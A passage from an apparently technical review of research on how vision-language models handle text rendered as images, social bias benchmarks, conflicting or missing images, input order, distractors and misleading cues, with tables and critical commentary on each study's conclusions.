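| None | Pictures of text | 32.31% | – |
| Ordinary text | Text | 62.21% | +0.30 |
| Pictures of text | Pictures of text | 49.00% | +16.70 |
| Pictures of text | Text | 62.34% | +0.43 |

The same material added almost nothing to the model's text score, so it can't have taught the model much about the subjects in MMLU. Xing and colleagues conclude that the 16.70-point gain comes mainly from learning to follow instructions in pictures. Just 9,000 examples raised the image score to 41.22 percent, which is also consistent with the model getting used to a format.

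The researchers don't report, however, how the model trained on ordinary text scores on pictures of text. If that training also raised the picture score by several points, less of the improvement would be due to the format. The picture-trained model still scored about 13 points lower on pictures than on text. Training on 658,000 examples brought the picture score to 52.52 percent, well below the text score.

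The remaining gap may partly reflect how tightly SeeTok packs its text. The letters are tiny, and on one test each image token stood for about 4.4 text tokens. This may also help explain why the untrained 3B model lost almost 30 points on MMLU, while REST found no loss there for the 7B version with large, clear text. Comparisons across model sizes should keep the rendering the same, because otherwise the effect of small text could be mistaken for an effect of scale.

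Xing and colleagues also found cases where pictures helped. A language model receives a word as one or a few tokens, without direct access to its letters, which makes counting letters hard. With no further training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted letters correctly 57.99 percent of the time when the words were given as text and 63.83 percent when they were given as images. The model was the same in both cases, so changing the input to images reduced this weakness of text, though only modestly.

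Models may also handle misspellings better in images than in text, because a typing error can split a word into completely different tokens but changes its appearance only slightly. On MMLU questions with scrambled letters, lookalike characters or altered words, the picture-trained model lost much less accuracy than the original model did with text. But it also had less accuracy to lose, because it started about 27 points above chance, compared with about 37 for the original. It had also received extra training that the original had not. Testing the picture-trained model on the same misspelled questions as text and as images would give a cleaner comparison.

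### Stereotypes in text and in pictures

Researchers use reasoning tests mainly to check whether a model loses an ability when content is presented as an image instead of text. They use social bias tests to check whether the model's bias increases. Many of these bias tests, including Melange, adapt short stories about two people from BBQ, a 2022 text benchmark.

Rezaei and colleagues based Melange on 12,640 of BBQ's ambiguous scenarios, covering age, gender, appearance, wealth, race, religion and disability. Their fairness score is the share of questions, from 0 to 1, that a model correctly answers with "unknown". All 23 models scored lower with pictures than with text, by an average of 0.291. Poor perception doesn't explain the loss, because the seven models that took the perception check described earlier identified the relevant trait 90 to 95 percent of the time, and leaving out the scenes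 where a model failed this check hardly changed its fairness score.

The losses don't follow a single pattern with size. In Qwen2.5-VL they shrink at every step up from 3B, at least in points, to 0.252 at 7B, 0.129 at 32B and 0.098 at 72B. In InternVL3.5, text scores rise and image scores fall from 8B to 14B to 38B, so the gap grows by any measure. InternVL3.5-38B has the largest loss of any model, 0.525.

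Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on the model family and not on size alone. They also suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may have less capacity to connect vision with language. They cite Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model of this kind, which lost 0.414, against 0.137 for the ordinary Qwen3.6-27B. But in the InternVL3.5 family, the 30B mixture-of-experts model lost only 0.132, far less than the ordinary 38B model, so the design doesn't explain much by itself.

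The text and picture versions of Melange differ in more than the picture. The answer options in the text version name people by their traits, such as "the older adult", while those in the picture version refer to the person on the left or the right. The picture version also drops the story. Some models may choose "unknown" more readily when the options spell out a stereotype, because the question then looks like a test of prejudice. A text version with "left" and "right" as options would show how much this matters.

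The missing story seems to matter less. Adding a neutral description of the scene to the picture raised fairness by only 0.047 on average. Fairness rose by 0.141 for InternVL3.5-38B, but that was only about a quarter of what the model had lost.

A lower fairness score doesn't necessarily mean stronger prejudice. The models were much less willing to say "unknown" with pictures than with text, but when they did pick one of the two people, they chose the stereotypical one less often, about 73 percent of the time with pictures and 85 percent with text.

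### A second test, and what a blank picture measures

*Fairness Failure Modes of Multimodal LLMs*, by Chen, Cai and colleagues, tests 28 models on MultiBBQ, another benchmark built on BBQ. MultiBBQ adds questions with enough information to answer, so it can detect a model that says "unknown" to everything, which Melange can't. GPT-4o almost always correctly answered "unknown" when the evidence was missing. But when the text supplied the evidence and the right answer either fitted or went against a stereotype, it was correct only 24.5 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was correct on 91.0 percent of such questions, so its good scores on ambiguous pictures don't come from always answering "unknown".

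The bias score is the share of answers that follow a stereotype when the right answer doesn't. Chen and colleagues combine the scores for three kinds of question into a total, giving extra weight to the worst score. The table shows these totals alongside the share of "unknown" answers to ambiguous pictures in both benchmarks.

| Model | "Unknown" in Melange | "Unknown" in MultiBBQ | Total bias in MultiBBQ |
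|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 12.9% | 14.8% | 44.83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.7% | 50.1% | 21.71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.6% | 75.6% | 11.24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.2% | 85.1% | 6.84% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 38.1% | 45.1% | 24.79% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.8% | 29.0% | 28.39% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 42.7% | 65.6% | 13.26% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 38.4% | 64.7% | 15.76% |

Larger models in a family are generally less biased, and Qwen2.5-VL follows this pattern on both benchmarks. In InternVL3.5, total bias on MultiBBQ rises from 4B to 8B and again from 14B to 38B, although the 38B model is still much less biased than the 4B. The 8B model is the worst of these four with MultiBBQ's pictures but the best with Melange's. InternVL3.5-38B's record loss in Melange is therefore weak evidence that scale amplifies bias, since the ranking changes when the same kind of question is asked with different pictures.

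Two other model families do not follow this pattern. Total bias rises from 46.00 percent in the smaller DeepSeek-VL model to 50.20 percent in the larger one. In LLaVA-1.6 it is 25.40 percent at 7B, 43.54 percent at 13B and 24.85 percent at 34B. Guessing may partly explain the 7B model's low score, because the model was right on only 34.6 percent of the questions that had an answer, close to the 33.3 percent expected from random choice.

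Chen and colleagues also claim that VLMs inherit bias from their backbones and amplify it. To measure the backbone's bias, they tested the VLMs with blank images. Fairness with blank images closely tracked fairness with real ones, and most models were less fair with real ones. But the test still runs the finished VLM, so it measures the effect of the image's content on that model and can't show what the original language model would have done.

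MultiBBQ removes traits from the text of its ambiguous questions and refers to "the person on the left" and "the person on the right". With a blank picture, the model has no information about which of them is older or which is a woman, so it can follow a stereotype only by accident. It can still fail to answer "unknown", however. The close match between results on blank and real pictures may therefore show mainly that some models abstain more readily than others. Bias that appears when the traits become visible isn't necessarily amplification, because the blank version gave the model no traits to be biased about.

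The published scores give a rough estimate of how often a model abstains and how often its guesses follow a stereotype, assuming that every answer other than "unknown" picks one of the two people. On ambiguous pictures without text, Qwen2.5-VL-3B picked someone 85 percent of the time, and 61 percent of those picks were stereotypical. The 72B model picked someone only 15 percent of the time, but 67 percent of its picks were stereotypical. In InternVL3.5, the stereotypical share rises from 53 percent at 1B to 66 percent at 38B. The larger models are much better at answering "unknown" when the picture is ambiguous, which greatly reduces the number of biased answers. The scores show no sign that the underlying associations get weaker. The associations may not be getting stronger either, because the questions on which a large model still guesses could be the ones with the strongest stereotypes.

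To find out whether those associations came from the backbone, researchers would need to give the original BBQ text to the language model before visual training and to the VLM afterwards. Melange reports the VLM's scores on text but not the backbone's, and MultiBBQ reports neither.

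## Tests with conflicting, distracting or missing images

A VLM that correctly answers a question about an image may have used the image or guessed from the question. To find out which, researchers make the text and image conflict, add irrelevant content, or remove the image.

### Guessing from the question

The original VQA, from 2015, had strong language priors, so a model could score well by giving the most common answer to each type of question, whatever the photograph showed. *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed as a game of cat and mouse. In 2017, VQAv2 paired each question with two photographs that had different answers. A model that ignores the photographs gives the same answer both times, so it can be right only once. In 2018, VQA-CP changed which answers were common between training and test. If the usual answer to "how many"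 questions is "two" in training but "three" in the test, a model that has learned to say "two" does badly. But questions carry a lot of information about their answers, as the breakdown of VQA earlier in this report showed, and later benchmarks have the same problem.

Madaan and colleagues checked 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. They tested models on each item in its original form, with the picture swapped for another item's, with the question swapped, and with both swapped as a baseline for chance. Judging by overall scores, only four benchmarks required both the picture and the question, and even these had some shortcuts. One of the four uses everyday photographs from the COCO collection. On its questions about the relative positions of objects, models given the wrong picture scored 54 percent, compared with 32 percent for chance. With the wrong picture, accuracy also beat the baseline by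 26 points on GQA, a test of reasoning about scenes, and by 35 points on AI2D, which uses science diagrams.

When the original question was replaced with the wrong one, accuracy on MMBench, a broad test of visual skills, was still 41 points above the baseline. In one example, the picture shows two animals and the new question asks where the giraffe is, but the answer options are still the original ones, "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory". The model picks the option that fits the picture. Madaan and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks designed to block text-only shortcuts have strengthened image-only shortcuts.

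Their results show that image-only shortcuts are common, but not that the redesigns caused them. MMMU-Pro is a version of the college-level test MMMU without the questions that text-only models could solve. With only the question to go on, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 10 points above chance on MMMU and 2 points above on MMMU-Pro. With only the image, it scored 4 and 3 points above chance. Here the redesign weakened the text shortcut and left the image shortcut about the same. Choosing the option that fits the picture is also fairly reasonable when the question makes no sense.

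The table shows accuracy, in percent, for the smallest and largest of the three Cambrian-1 models they tested.

| Benchmark | Size | Right picture and question | Right question only | Right picture only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 8B | 42 | 35 | 29 | 25 |
| MMMU | 34B | 49 | 42 | 31 | 26 |
| AI2D | 8B | 73 | 56 | 29 | 25 |
| AI2D | 34B | 80 | 64 | 31 | 28 |
| MMBench (Chinese) | 8B | 76 | 27 | 68 | 23 |
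| MMBench (Chinese) | 34B | 85 | 35 | 73 | 26 |

Madaan and colleagues say that scale can worsen reliance on a single modality. On MMMU, the larger model scored 7 points higher from the question alone, but it also scored 7 points higher with the right picture, so the picture added as much as it did for the smaller model. A model that knows more can answer more questions without the picture, but that doesn't mean it uses pictures less. The models also have backbones from different families, so size isn't the only difference between them.

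### When the text contradicts the picture

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten VLMs text that openly contradicted the image, using 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For all but the web pages, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the right answer and another that supported a wrong one. The models got the image, the question and one of these descriptions, with a warning that the text might contain errors. For web pages, the text was the page's code with a misleading brand name inserted, which phishing sites can do to avoid detection.

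Their main measure covers only questions where a model gives one answer from the image alone and a different one from the text alone:

text preference = answers that follow the text / answers that follow either the text or the image

With false descriptions of photographs, text preference was 10 percent for Claude Sonnet, 27 for GPT-4o and 29 for Qwen2-VL-7B. The lighter commercial models followed the text far more often, at 52 percent for GPT-4o mini and 83 for Claude Haiku. One openly available family, LLaVA-NeXT, allows a comparison by size:

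| Task | Size | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with false text | Loss in points | Text preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 50.8 | 85.5% |
| Photographs | 13B | 81.0% | 37.6% | 43.4 | 74.4% |
| Photographs | 34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 40.1 | 67.6% |
| Documents | 7B | 53.6% | 10.0% | 43.6 | 87.8% |
| Documents | 13B | 57.7% | 11.0% | 46.7 | 86.8% |
| Documents | 34B | 64.0% | 15.1% | 48.9 | 82.7% |
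| Mathematics | 7B | 35.8% | 19.7% | 16.1 | 84.2% |
| Mathematics | 13B | 36.2% | 20.6% | 15.6 | 80.8% |
| Mathematics | 34B | 34.0% | 21.7% | 12.3 | 67.6% |
| Web pages | 7B | 78.6% | 55.3% | 23.3 | 59.2% |
| Web pages | 13B | 83.0% | 60.0% | 23.0 | 40.7% |
| Web pages | 34B | 66.3% | 53.5% | 12.8 | 23.5% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that a larger language model reduces text bias slightly and that the effect then levels off. They base this on the photographs, where text preference fell by 11 points from 7B to 13B and by 7 points from 13B to 34B. They also compared how often models follow true and false descriptions. The 7B model followed both about 86 percent of the time. The 13B model followed true descriptions about 12 points more often than false ones, and the 34B model did no better than the 13B.

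Text preference didn't level off on the other tasks. For documents and mathematics, most of the fall came between the 13B and 34B models. For web pages, it fell from 59 to 23 percent.

The losses in accuracy are less encouraging. On documents, false text lowered the 34B model's accuracy by more points than the 7B model's. It also multiplied the 34B model's error rate by a larger factor, though the odds of an error rose by about the same factor in both models. The 34B model lost little accuracy on web pages, partly because its normal accuracy there was already low.

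Deng and colleagues suggest that text bias comes from an imbalance in training data. For a model trained on N text-only examples and M multimodal ones, their upper limit on multimodal error includes the term N/(N + M) × ε, where ε is the error that one kind of data causes on the other. Their limit on text error includes M/(N + M) × ε instead. With nine text examples for every multimodal one, these terms are 0.9ε and 0.1ε. This explanation fits VLMs built on language models, but the actual errors may be smaller than these limits.

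### Familiar objects with one change

A model's prior knowledge can also mislead it. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked neutral questions about the pictures, such as how many legs the animal has. Five models from early 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy was 17.05 percent on the altered pictures, and about 1 percent on those of birds with an extra leg.

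The models gave the familiar answer 75.70 percent of the time, and these answers made up about 91 percent of their errors. If the models were simply bad at counting, their wrong answers would probably vary more.

Vo and colleagues think the models learned much of this bias from text. When they added the subject's name to the altered pictures, accuracy dropped by another 2 to 6 points. But photographs also show chickens with two legs, so the bias could come from images as well. The models made similar mistakes on grids that the researchers invented, where one cell broke the pattern of the cells around it. The models couldn't have read about those grids in training, so at least some of the errors come from a tendency to continue the pattern in the picture rather than from a language prior.

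### Questions with no image at all

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested models with 200 questions about images that were never supplied. On average, the models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing images without expressing doubt more than 60 percent of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90 to 100 percent for most models.

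They also removed the images from six standard benchmarks. Across four models, accuracy without images was on average 70 to 80 percent of normal accuracy. They published exact counts for three models on tests of microscopy (MicroVQA), medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) and college subjects (MMMU-Pro), which give these percentages:

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Share kept |
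|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% |
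| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% |

Asadi and colleagues say that in every case, the models' scores without images were higher than the gain from adding images. The counts here contradict that claim for Gemini-3-Pro on the microscopy and medical tests. On all three benchmarks, images added about twice as many points for Gemini-3-Pro as for its predecessor, Gemini-2.5-Pro. The newer model may be better at using images, or it may have refused more often when there was no image.

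The shares also include lucky guesses. The medical questions have five options, so random guessing gets 20 percent right. Subtracting 20 points from both scores lowers the share of accuracy that GPT-5.1 keeps on that test from 67 percent to 52 percent.

To get a fairer test, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without its image. This removed about three quarters of each benchmark, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscopy test fell from 61.5 to 15.4 percent. Some of this reduction is a side effect of the method. Three models choosing at random among five options would remove 49 percent of the questions by luck. The method also tends to keep questions where the most plausible option is wrong, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20 percent expected from guessing.

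In another experiment, they trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the large commercial models they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Like the early VQA models, it had learned to predict likely answers from the questions alone. The commercial models hadn't had this training, so the comparison is better evidence about the benchmark than about how those models use X-rays.

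Like the blank-image test described earlier, these experiments can't show whether a model uses a picture when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) estimates this by comparing a model's answers with and without the picture, but a model that gives the same answer both times may still have used the picture to confirm a guess.

### Three reasons for the same wrong answer

A VLM might say that a three-legged chicken has two legs for at least three reasons. It may have failed to detect the extra leg. It may have detected the leg but given more weight to what it learned about chickens. Or it may have treated the leg as a flaw in the picture and given the answer the examiner seemed to want.

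Poor vision can't explain most of the failures in *Words or Vision*. LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered 79 percent of the photograph questions correctly with no extra text and 29 percent with false text. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, some with misleading text, raised its accuracy with false text to 71 percent, a gain three times as large as that from using the 34B model instead of the 7B. But fine-tuning doesn't show whether the model was biased toward the text or had misunderstood the task, because the examples also teach it what the task requires.

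Deng and colleagues also told the models to focus on the image. When the text was false, this raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy only from 29 to 34 percent, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 51 to 55 percent. Either few of the errors come from misunderstanding the task, or these models are bad at following such instructions. The models also tended to follow whichever source, image or text, gave them a more confident answer on its own. This suggests that they weigh the two sources, even if they often give text too much weight.

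The causes of the errors on altered objects are harder to separate. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, accuracy rose by 21.09 points. Removing the background takes away cues to the familiar answer, but it may also make the altered part easier to find. The models also struggled with yes-or-no questions, such as whether an animal shown with an extra leg has four legs. A model could fail this question because it missed the extra leg, or because it noticed the leg but trusted its stored knowledge.

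*Mirage* provides the best evidence that models respond to what a test seems to require. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 twice on the same questions without images. The second time, they told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks, although it had the same information about the answers. They think that the model works differently when it responds as if there were an image. Alternatively, it may just answer more cautiously when told that the image is missing. In a separate test, naming the benchmark in the prompt increased Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy. The name may have helped it recall questions from its training data, or the kinds of answers that are usually correct on that benchmark.

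### Image first or question first

Putting the question before the image shouldn't change the answer, so the loss of accuracy when it does counts as brittleness here. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Every model did better on every benchmark with the image first, by 6 to 26 points. On MMStar, a set of questions chosen to require the picture, InternVL2-8B's accuracy dropped from 61.6 percent to 35.5 percent with the question first. For comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 26.6 percent on MMStar with no picture.

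In these models the vision encoder processes the image separately from the question, so their order can't affect what the encoder detects. The failure must arise in the language model. Gupta and Gandelsman located it by copying internal vectors from an image-first run into a question-first run. Copying them in the early layers had almost no effect, but doing so in a narrow band of middle layers sharply restored accuracy.

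They also developed a fix that doesn't require correct answers. For each test question, the model trains for a few steps to bring its question-first prediction closer to its image-first one, and is then reset. This raised InternVL2-8B's question-first score on MMStar to 61.5 percent. The score is weak evidence of what the model could do with the question first, because the model learns from its own image-first prediction for the same question.

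The weakness may come from the language model backbone. Deng and colleagues found that Phi3.5 trusted text more when the text came before the image, and suggest that VLMs inherit sensitivity to position from language models. Researchers could test this by giving the backbone a written passage in place of the image and varying whether the question comes first.

Neither study shows whether larger models are less sensitive to order. From Qwen2.5-VL-7B to the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap shrank from 15.2 to 9.5 points on diagrams but grew from 16.8 to 19.0 on MMStar. *Where the Image Sits* (2026) describes a useful control that replaces the picture with plain grey. If moving the grey image still changes the answer, the cause is the position or the text, not the picture's content.

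### Longer reasoning and visual distractors

Developers can also scale a model by letting it write more reasoning before it answers. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps when a picture contains irrelevant objects. The four models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so reasoning length varied much more than model size.

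In one task, the model must name the category of the main object in a scene that also contains one to four distractors. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking correctly called a ray a fish, but answered "vehicle" when the scene also contained a tyre. More distractors lowered accuracy, especially when they suggested a different category, but did not make the reasoning longer. Qwen3-VL's replies averaged 397 tokens with one distractor and 361 with four.

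By contrast, increasing the number of irrelevant sentences in the question from one to four lengthened the average reasoning on mathematics problems from 2,558 to 3,181 words. About 95 to 97 percent of the model's replies mentioned these sentences, but only about 25 percent mentioned irrelevant figures in the picture. Researchers have found a similar pattern in text-only models. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy in every model tested on text benchmarks with distractors. VLMs may therefore inherit text-only models' trouble with irrelevant text, while visual distractors add another problem.

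Bae and colleagues also found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy. They collected five replies to each question and compared the shorter with the longer, so question difficulty can't explain the difference. But a reply that starts badly may become both long and wrong, without the length causing the error. When the researchers used prompts to set a reasoning budget, replies became much longer but accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 3 Flash, which has a built-in setting for how much it reasons, was less accurate on the high setting than on the low one. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy on altered objects rose to about 40 percent as reasoning increased, then declined.

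The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length. Qwen3-VL's accuracy was above 97 percent when fewer than 20 percent of the visual details it mentioned related to distractors, but close to zero when more than half did. Preventing the final answer from drawing directly on those details improved accuracy, which suggests that they helped cause the errors.

Bae and colleagues found a similar problem on Waterbirds, a test in which the model classifies birds as waterbirds or landbirds. The background either matches the bird's habitat or is misleading, as when a waterbird appears on land.

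| Model | Accuracy, matching background | Accuracy, misleading background | Length, matching (tokens) | Length, misleading (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 93.6% | 76.4% | 636 | 830 |
| Intern-S1-mini | 93.2% | 56.7% | 493 | 673 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 94.4% | 80.7% | 341 | 498 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | 93.9% | 63.0% | 301 | 311 |

Three of the four models reasoned much longer when the background was misleading, unlike in the tests with added objects, but the extra reasoning didn't prevent the errors. Telling the models to reason from the bird's own features raised accuracy on misleading backgrounds by 1.8 to 4.0 points, and three of the four then wrote less.

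## Surveys of released models of different sizes

The four models in the Waterbirds test were about the same size, so we can't tell from their results whether a larger model is harder to mislead. Training a series of models to find out is expensive, so some researchers test models that developers have already released in several sizes. These surveys cover far more models than a controlled experiment, but the researchers can't control how the developers trained them.

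### Misleading cues in 194 contrastive models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 contrastive models, almost all of the public OpenCLIP collection. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They classify a picture by choosing among captions, one for each category.

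ImageNet measured ordinary accuracy. In the CelebA test, the model must decide whether a celebrity in a photograph has blonde hair, and gender is the misleading cue because the collection has few blonde men. Each UrbanCars picture combines a car, a background and another object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The model must decide whether the car is an urban type (such as a sedan) or a country type (such as a pickup), and the background and the other object are the misleading cues. A pickup on a city street beside a traffic light is a hard case because both cues suggest an urban car.

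The score on CelebA and UrbanCars is worst-group accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst

CelebA has four subgroups, one for each combination of hair colour and gender, and UrbanCars has eight. If a model gets 90 percent right in seven of eight equally sized subgroups and 30 percent in the eighth, its average accuracy is 82.5 percent, but its worst-group accuracy is 30 percent.

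The table shows rank correlations between these scores and three properties of the models. A value of 1 means that the property and the score put the models in the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of image tokens | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

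Sarridis and colleagues conclude that model size matters less as the number of misleading cues grows, but the face photographs and artificial car scenes they compare differ in many other ways. The subgroups within UrbanCars allow a cleaner comparison. The correlation between model size and accuracy is 0.52 when both cues fit the right answer, 0.49 when only the background is misleading, 0.25 when only the object is, and 0.16 when both are. The kind of cue therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number, since a misleading object alone about halves the correlation and a misleading background alone barely changes it.

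All four correlations are positive, but the one for worst-group accuracy is close to zero, possibly because some models favor one answer. A model that answers "country" too often does well on country cars in city scenes and badly on urban cars in country scenes. Averaging the two accuracies partly hides this bias, but worst-group accuracy counts only the lower one. Some scores are far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which is consistent with this explanation.

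The wording of the captions can produce such a lean. With a different set of captions, the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak but unlikely to be chance with 194 models. Larger models may therefore be slightly better at resisting two misleading cues, though this advantage is much less clear than their advantage on ImageNet.

### Larger versions of the same model

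Correlations across so many models mix the effect of size with the effects of everything else that differs between them. The researchers also found 11 groups of models that differ in size but have the same design, training data, image resolution and patch size. These groups provide 26 pairs of a smaller and a larger model. On average, the larger model scored 2.63 points higher on ImageNet, 0.56 points lower on CelebA and 4.22 points lower on UrbanCars.

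The ImageNet result is consistent, with gains in 25 of the 26 pairs. The UrbanCars average combines 12 gains, 13 losses and one tie, and many of the changes are enormous. Here are five of the groups:

| Design | Training data | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | LAION-2B | 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0%, 78.4% |
| CLIP | CommonCrawl-2.5B | 48.0%, 26.8%, 55.6% |
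| CLIPA (low resolution) | DataComp-1B | 52.8%, 79.2%, 58.4% |
| SigLIP2 (low resolution) | WebLI-10B | 82.4%, 34.4%, 50.4% |
| CLIP (high resolution) | MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 76.8%, 31.2% |

These rows show no consistent relationship between model size and performance. The second-smallest model is the worst in the group of CLIP models trained on LAION-2B but the best in the CLIPA group. The average loss depends heavily on SigLIP and SigLIP2, two related designs from Google that account for nine of the 26 pairs. Those nine pairs lose an average of 14.9 points, while the other 17 gain an average of 1.5.

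The result also depends on how the pairs are counted, because a group with four sizes provides six overlapping pairs. If we compare only the smallest and largest model in each group, the larger model does better in four groups, worse in six and the same in one, for an average loss of 10.8 points. Making these models larger doesn't reliably protect them against misleading cues, though the data don't show that it reliably harms them either.

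### Data size and curation

The amount of training data looks like a better predictor of robustness. Its correlation with accuracy stays between 0.50 and 0.61 in all the UrbanCars subgroups, even when both cues mislead. But the average scores for different training sets suggest that this benefit may run out. CommonPool is a set of unfiltered web data that comes in four sizes, and DataComp is a filtered version:

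| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool | 13 million | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| CommonPool | 128 million | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| CommonPool | 1 billion | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool | 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |
| DataComp | 1 billion | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |

On UrbanCars, nearly all of the improvement comes before 1 billion pairs. Models trained on LAION-400M average 60.3 percent there, and those trained on WebLI-10B, which is 25 times as large, average only 63.2 percent. Part of the overall correlation may therefore reflect models with so little training data that they barely work. These averages cover models of different designs and sizes, so they can only suggest where more data stops helping.

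Data quality is another possible explanation. Sarridis and colleagues attribute a 25-point gap on UrbanCars to curation alone, meaning the selection of better image-text pairs. Models trained on the curated set DFNDR-2B average 78.7 percent, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an uncurated set of similar size, average 54.1 percent. But DFNDR-2B comes from the same project as MobileCLIP2, a family of small models that also ranks first when models are grouped by design, so the advantage could come partly from the models. Models trained on DFN-2B, another curated set of this size, average 62.8 percent, and those trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B average 49.7 percent, less than those trained on the uncurated set.

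DataComp and CommonPool allow a somewhat fairer test of filtering. At 1 billion pairs, filtering is associated with a 28-point gain on CelebA and no gain on UrbanCars. The researchers also compared training sets within seven groups of otherwise matching models, and larger and curated sets tended to do better. Curation probably helps, but usually by less than 25 points.

More image tokens also seem to help on UrbanCars. Enlarging the patches from 16 to 32 pixels, which leaves a quarter as many tokens, lowered worst-group accuracy in six of seven matched pairs and by 6.8 points on average. On CelebA, the same change raised worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points on average, possibly because a close-up of a face needs less fine detail than a street scene with several objects.

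These results also matter for models that answer in text, because some of them, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, use contrastive encoders from the SigLIP line. One SigLIP model in the survey has a worst-group accuracy of 86.4 percent on UrbanCars, while a SigLIP2 model of the same size class, with slightly higher ImageNet accuracy, has 48.8 percent. If a VLM inherits its encoder's weakness to misleading cues, the choice of encoder could matter more than the size of the language model. However, developers often train the encoder further, which may change how it handles these cues.

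### Damaged pictures

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measured something closer to brittleness as defined earlier, by comparing a model's accuracy on clean pictures with its accuracy on damaged copies. It used 49 kinds of damage, most of them at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. The main results cover nine models that answer in text, from four families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The questions come from MMBench and MMMU-Pro.

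| Damage to the picture | Average loss on MMBench, in points |
|---|---|
| Enlarged to six times its size | 30.7 |
| Strongly warped, as if printed on stretched rubber | 25.3 |
| Turned upside down | 10.3 |
| Colours inverted | 10.1 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Mirrored left to right | 6.9 |

How bad image damage looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it lowers a model's score. Glass blur shuffles nearby pixels, as if the picture were seen through frosted glass. The mild version lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by about 7 points, and the strong version by only 4. Heavy JPEG compression, which leaves visible blocks in the picture, lowered the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models' scores by less than 1 point. Saxena and colleagues suspect that enlarging and warping disturb the pattern inside each small patch that the encoder processes, while compression mostly leaves it intact, but they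 haven't tested this explanation.

Some of these losses aren't brittleness, because altering an image can change the right answer. Mirroring a picture swaps left and right, and inverting its colours turns a white car black. Strong warping can destroy a detail the question asks about. Losses from enlarging or mild blur are better examples of brittleness, since a person could usually still answer.

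Saxena and colleagues write that "robustness is not a function of parameter count", but their results within model families are less clear. The table shows each model's average loss over all 133 settings, calculated from their reported figures. The last column shows how many points a clean picture adds to accuracy on MMMU-Pro, compared with no picture.

| Model | Average loss on MMBench | Average loss on MMMU-Pro | Gain from the picture on MMMU-Pro |
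|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.9 | −0.5 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.5 | 0.5 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 1.7 | 2.1 | 17.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 3.5 | 1.4 | 12.3 |
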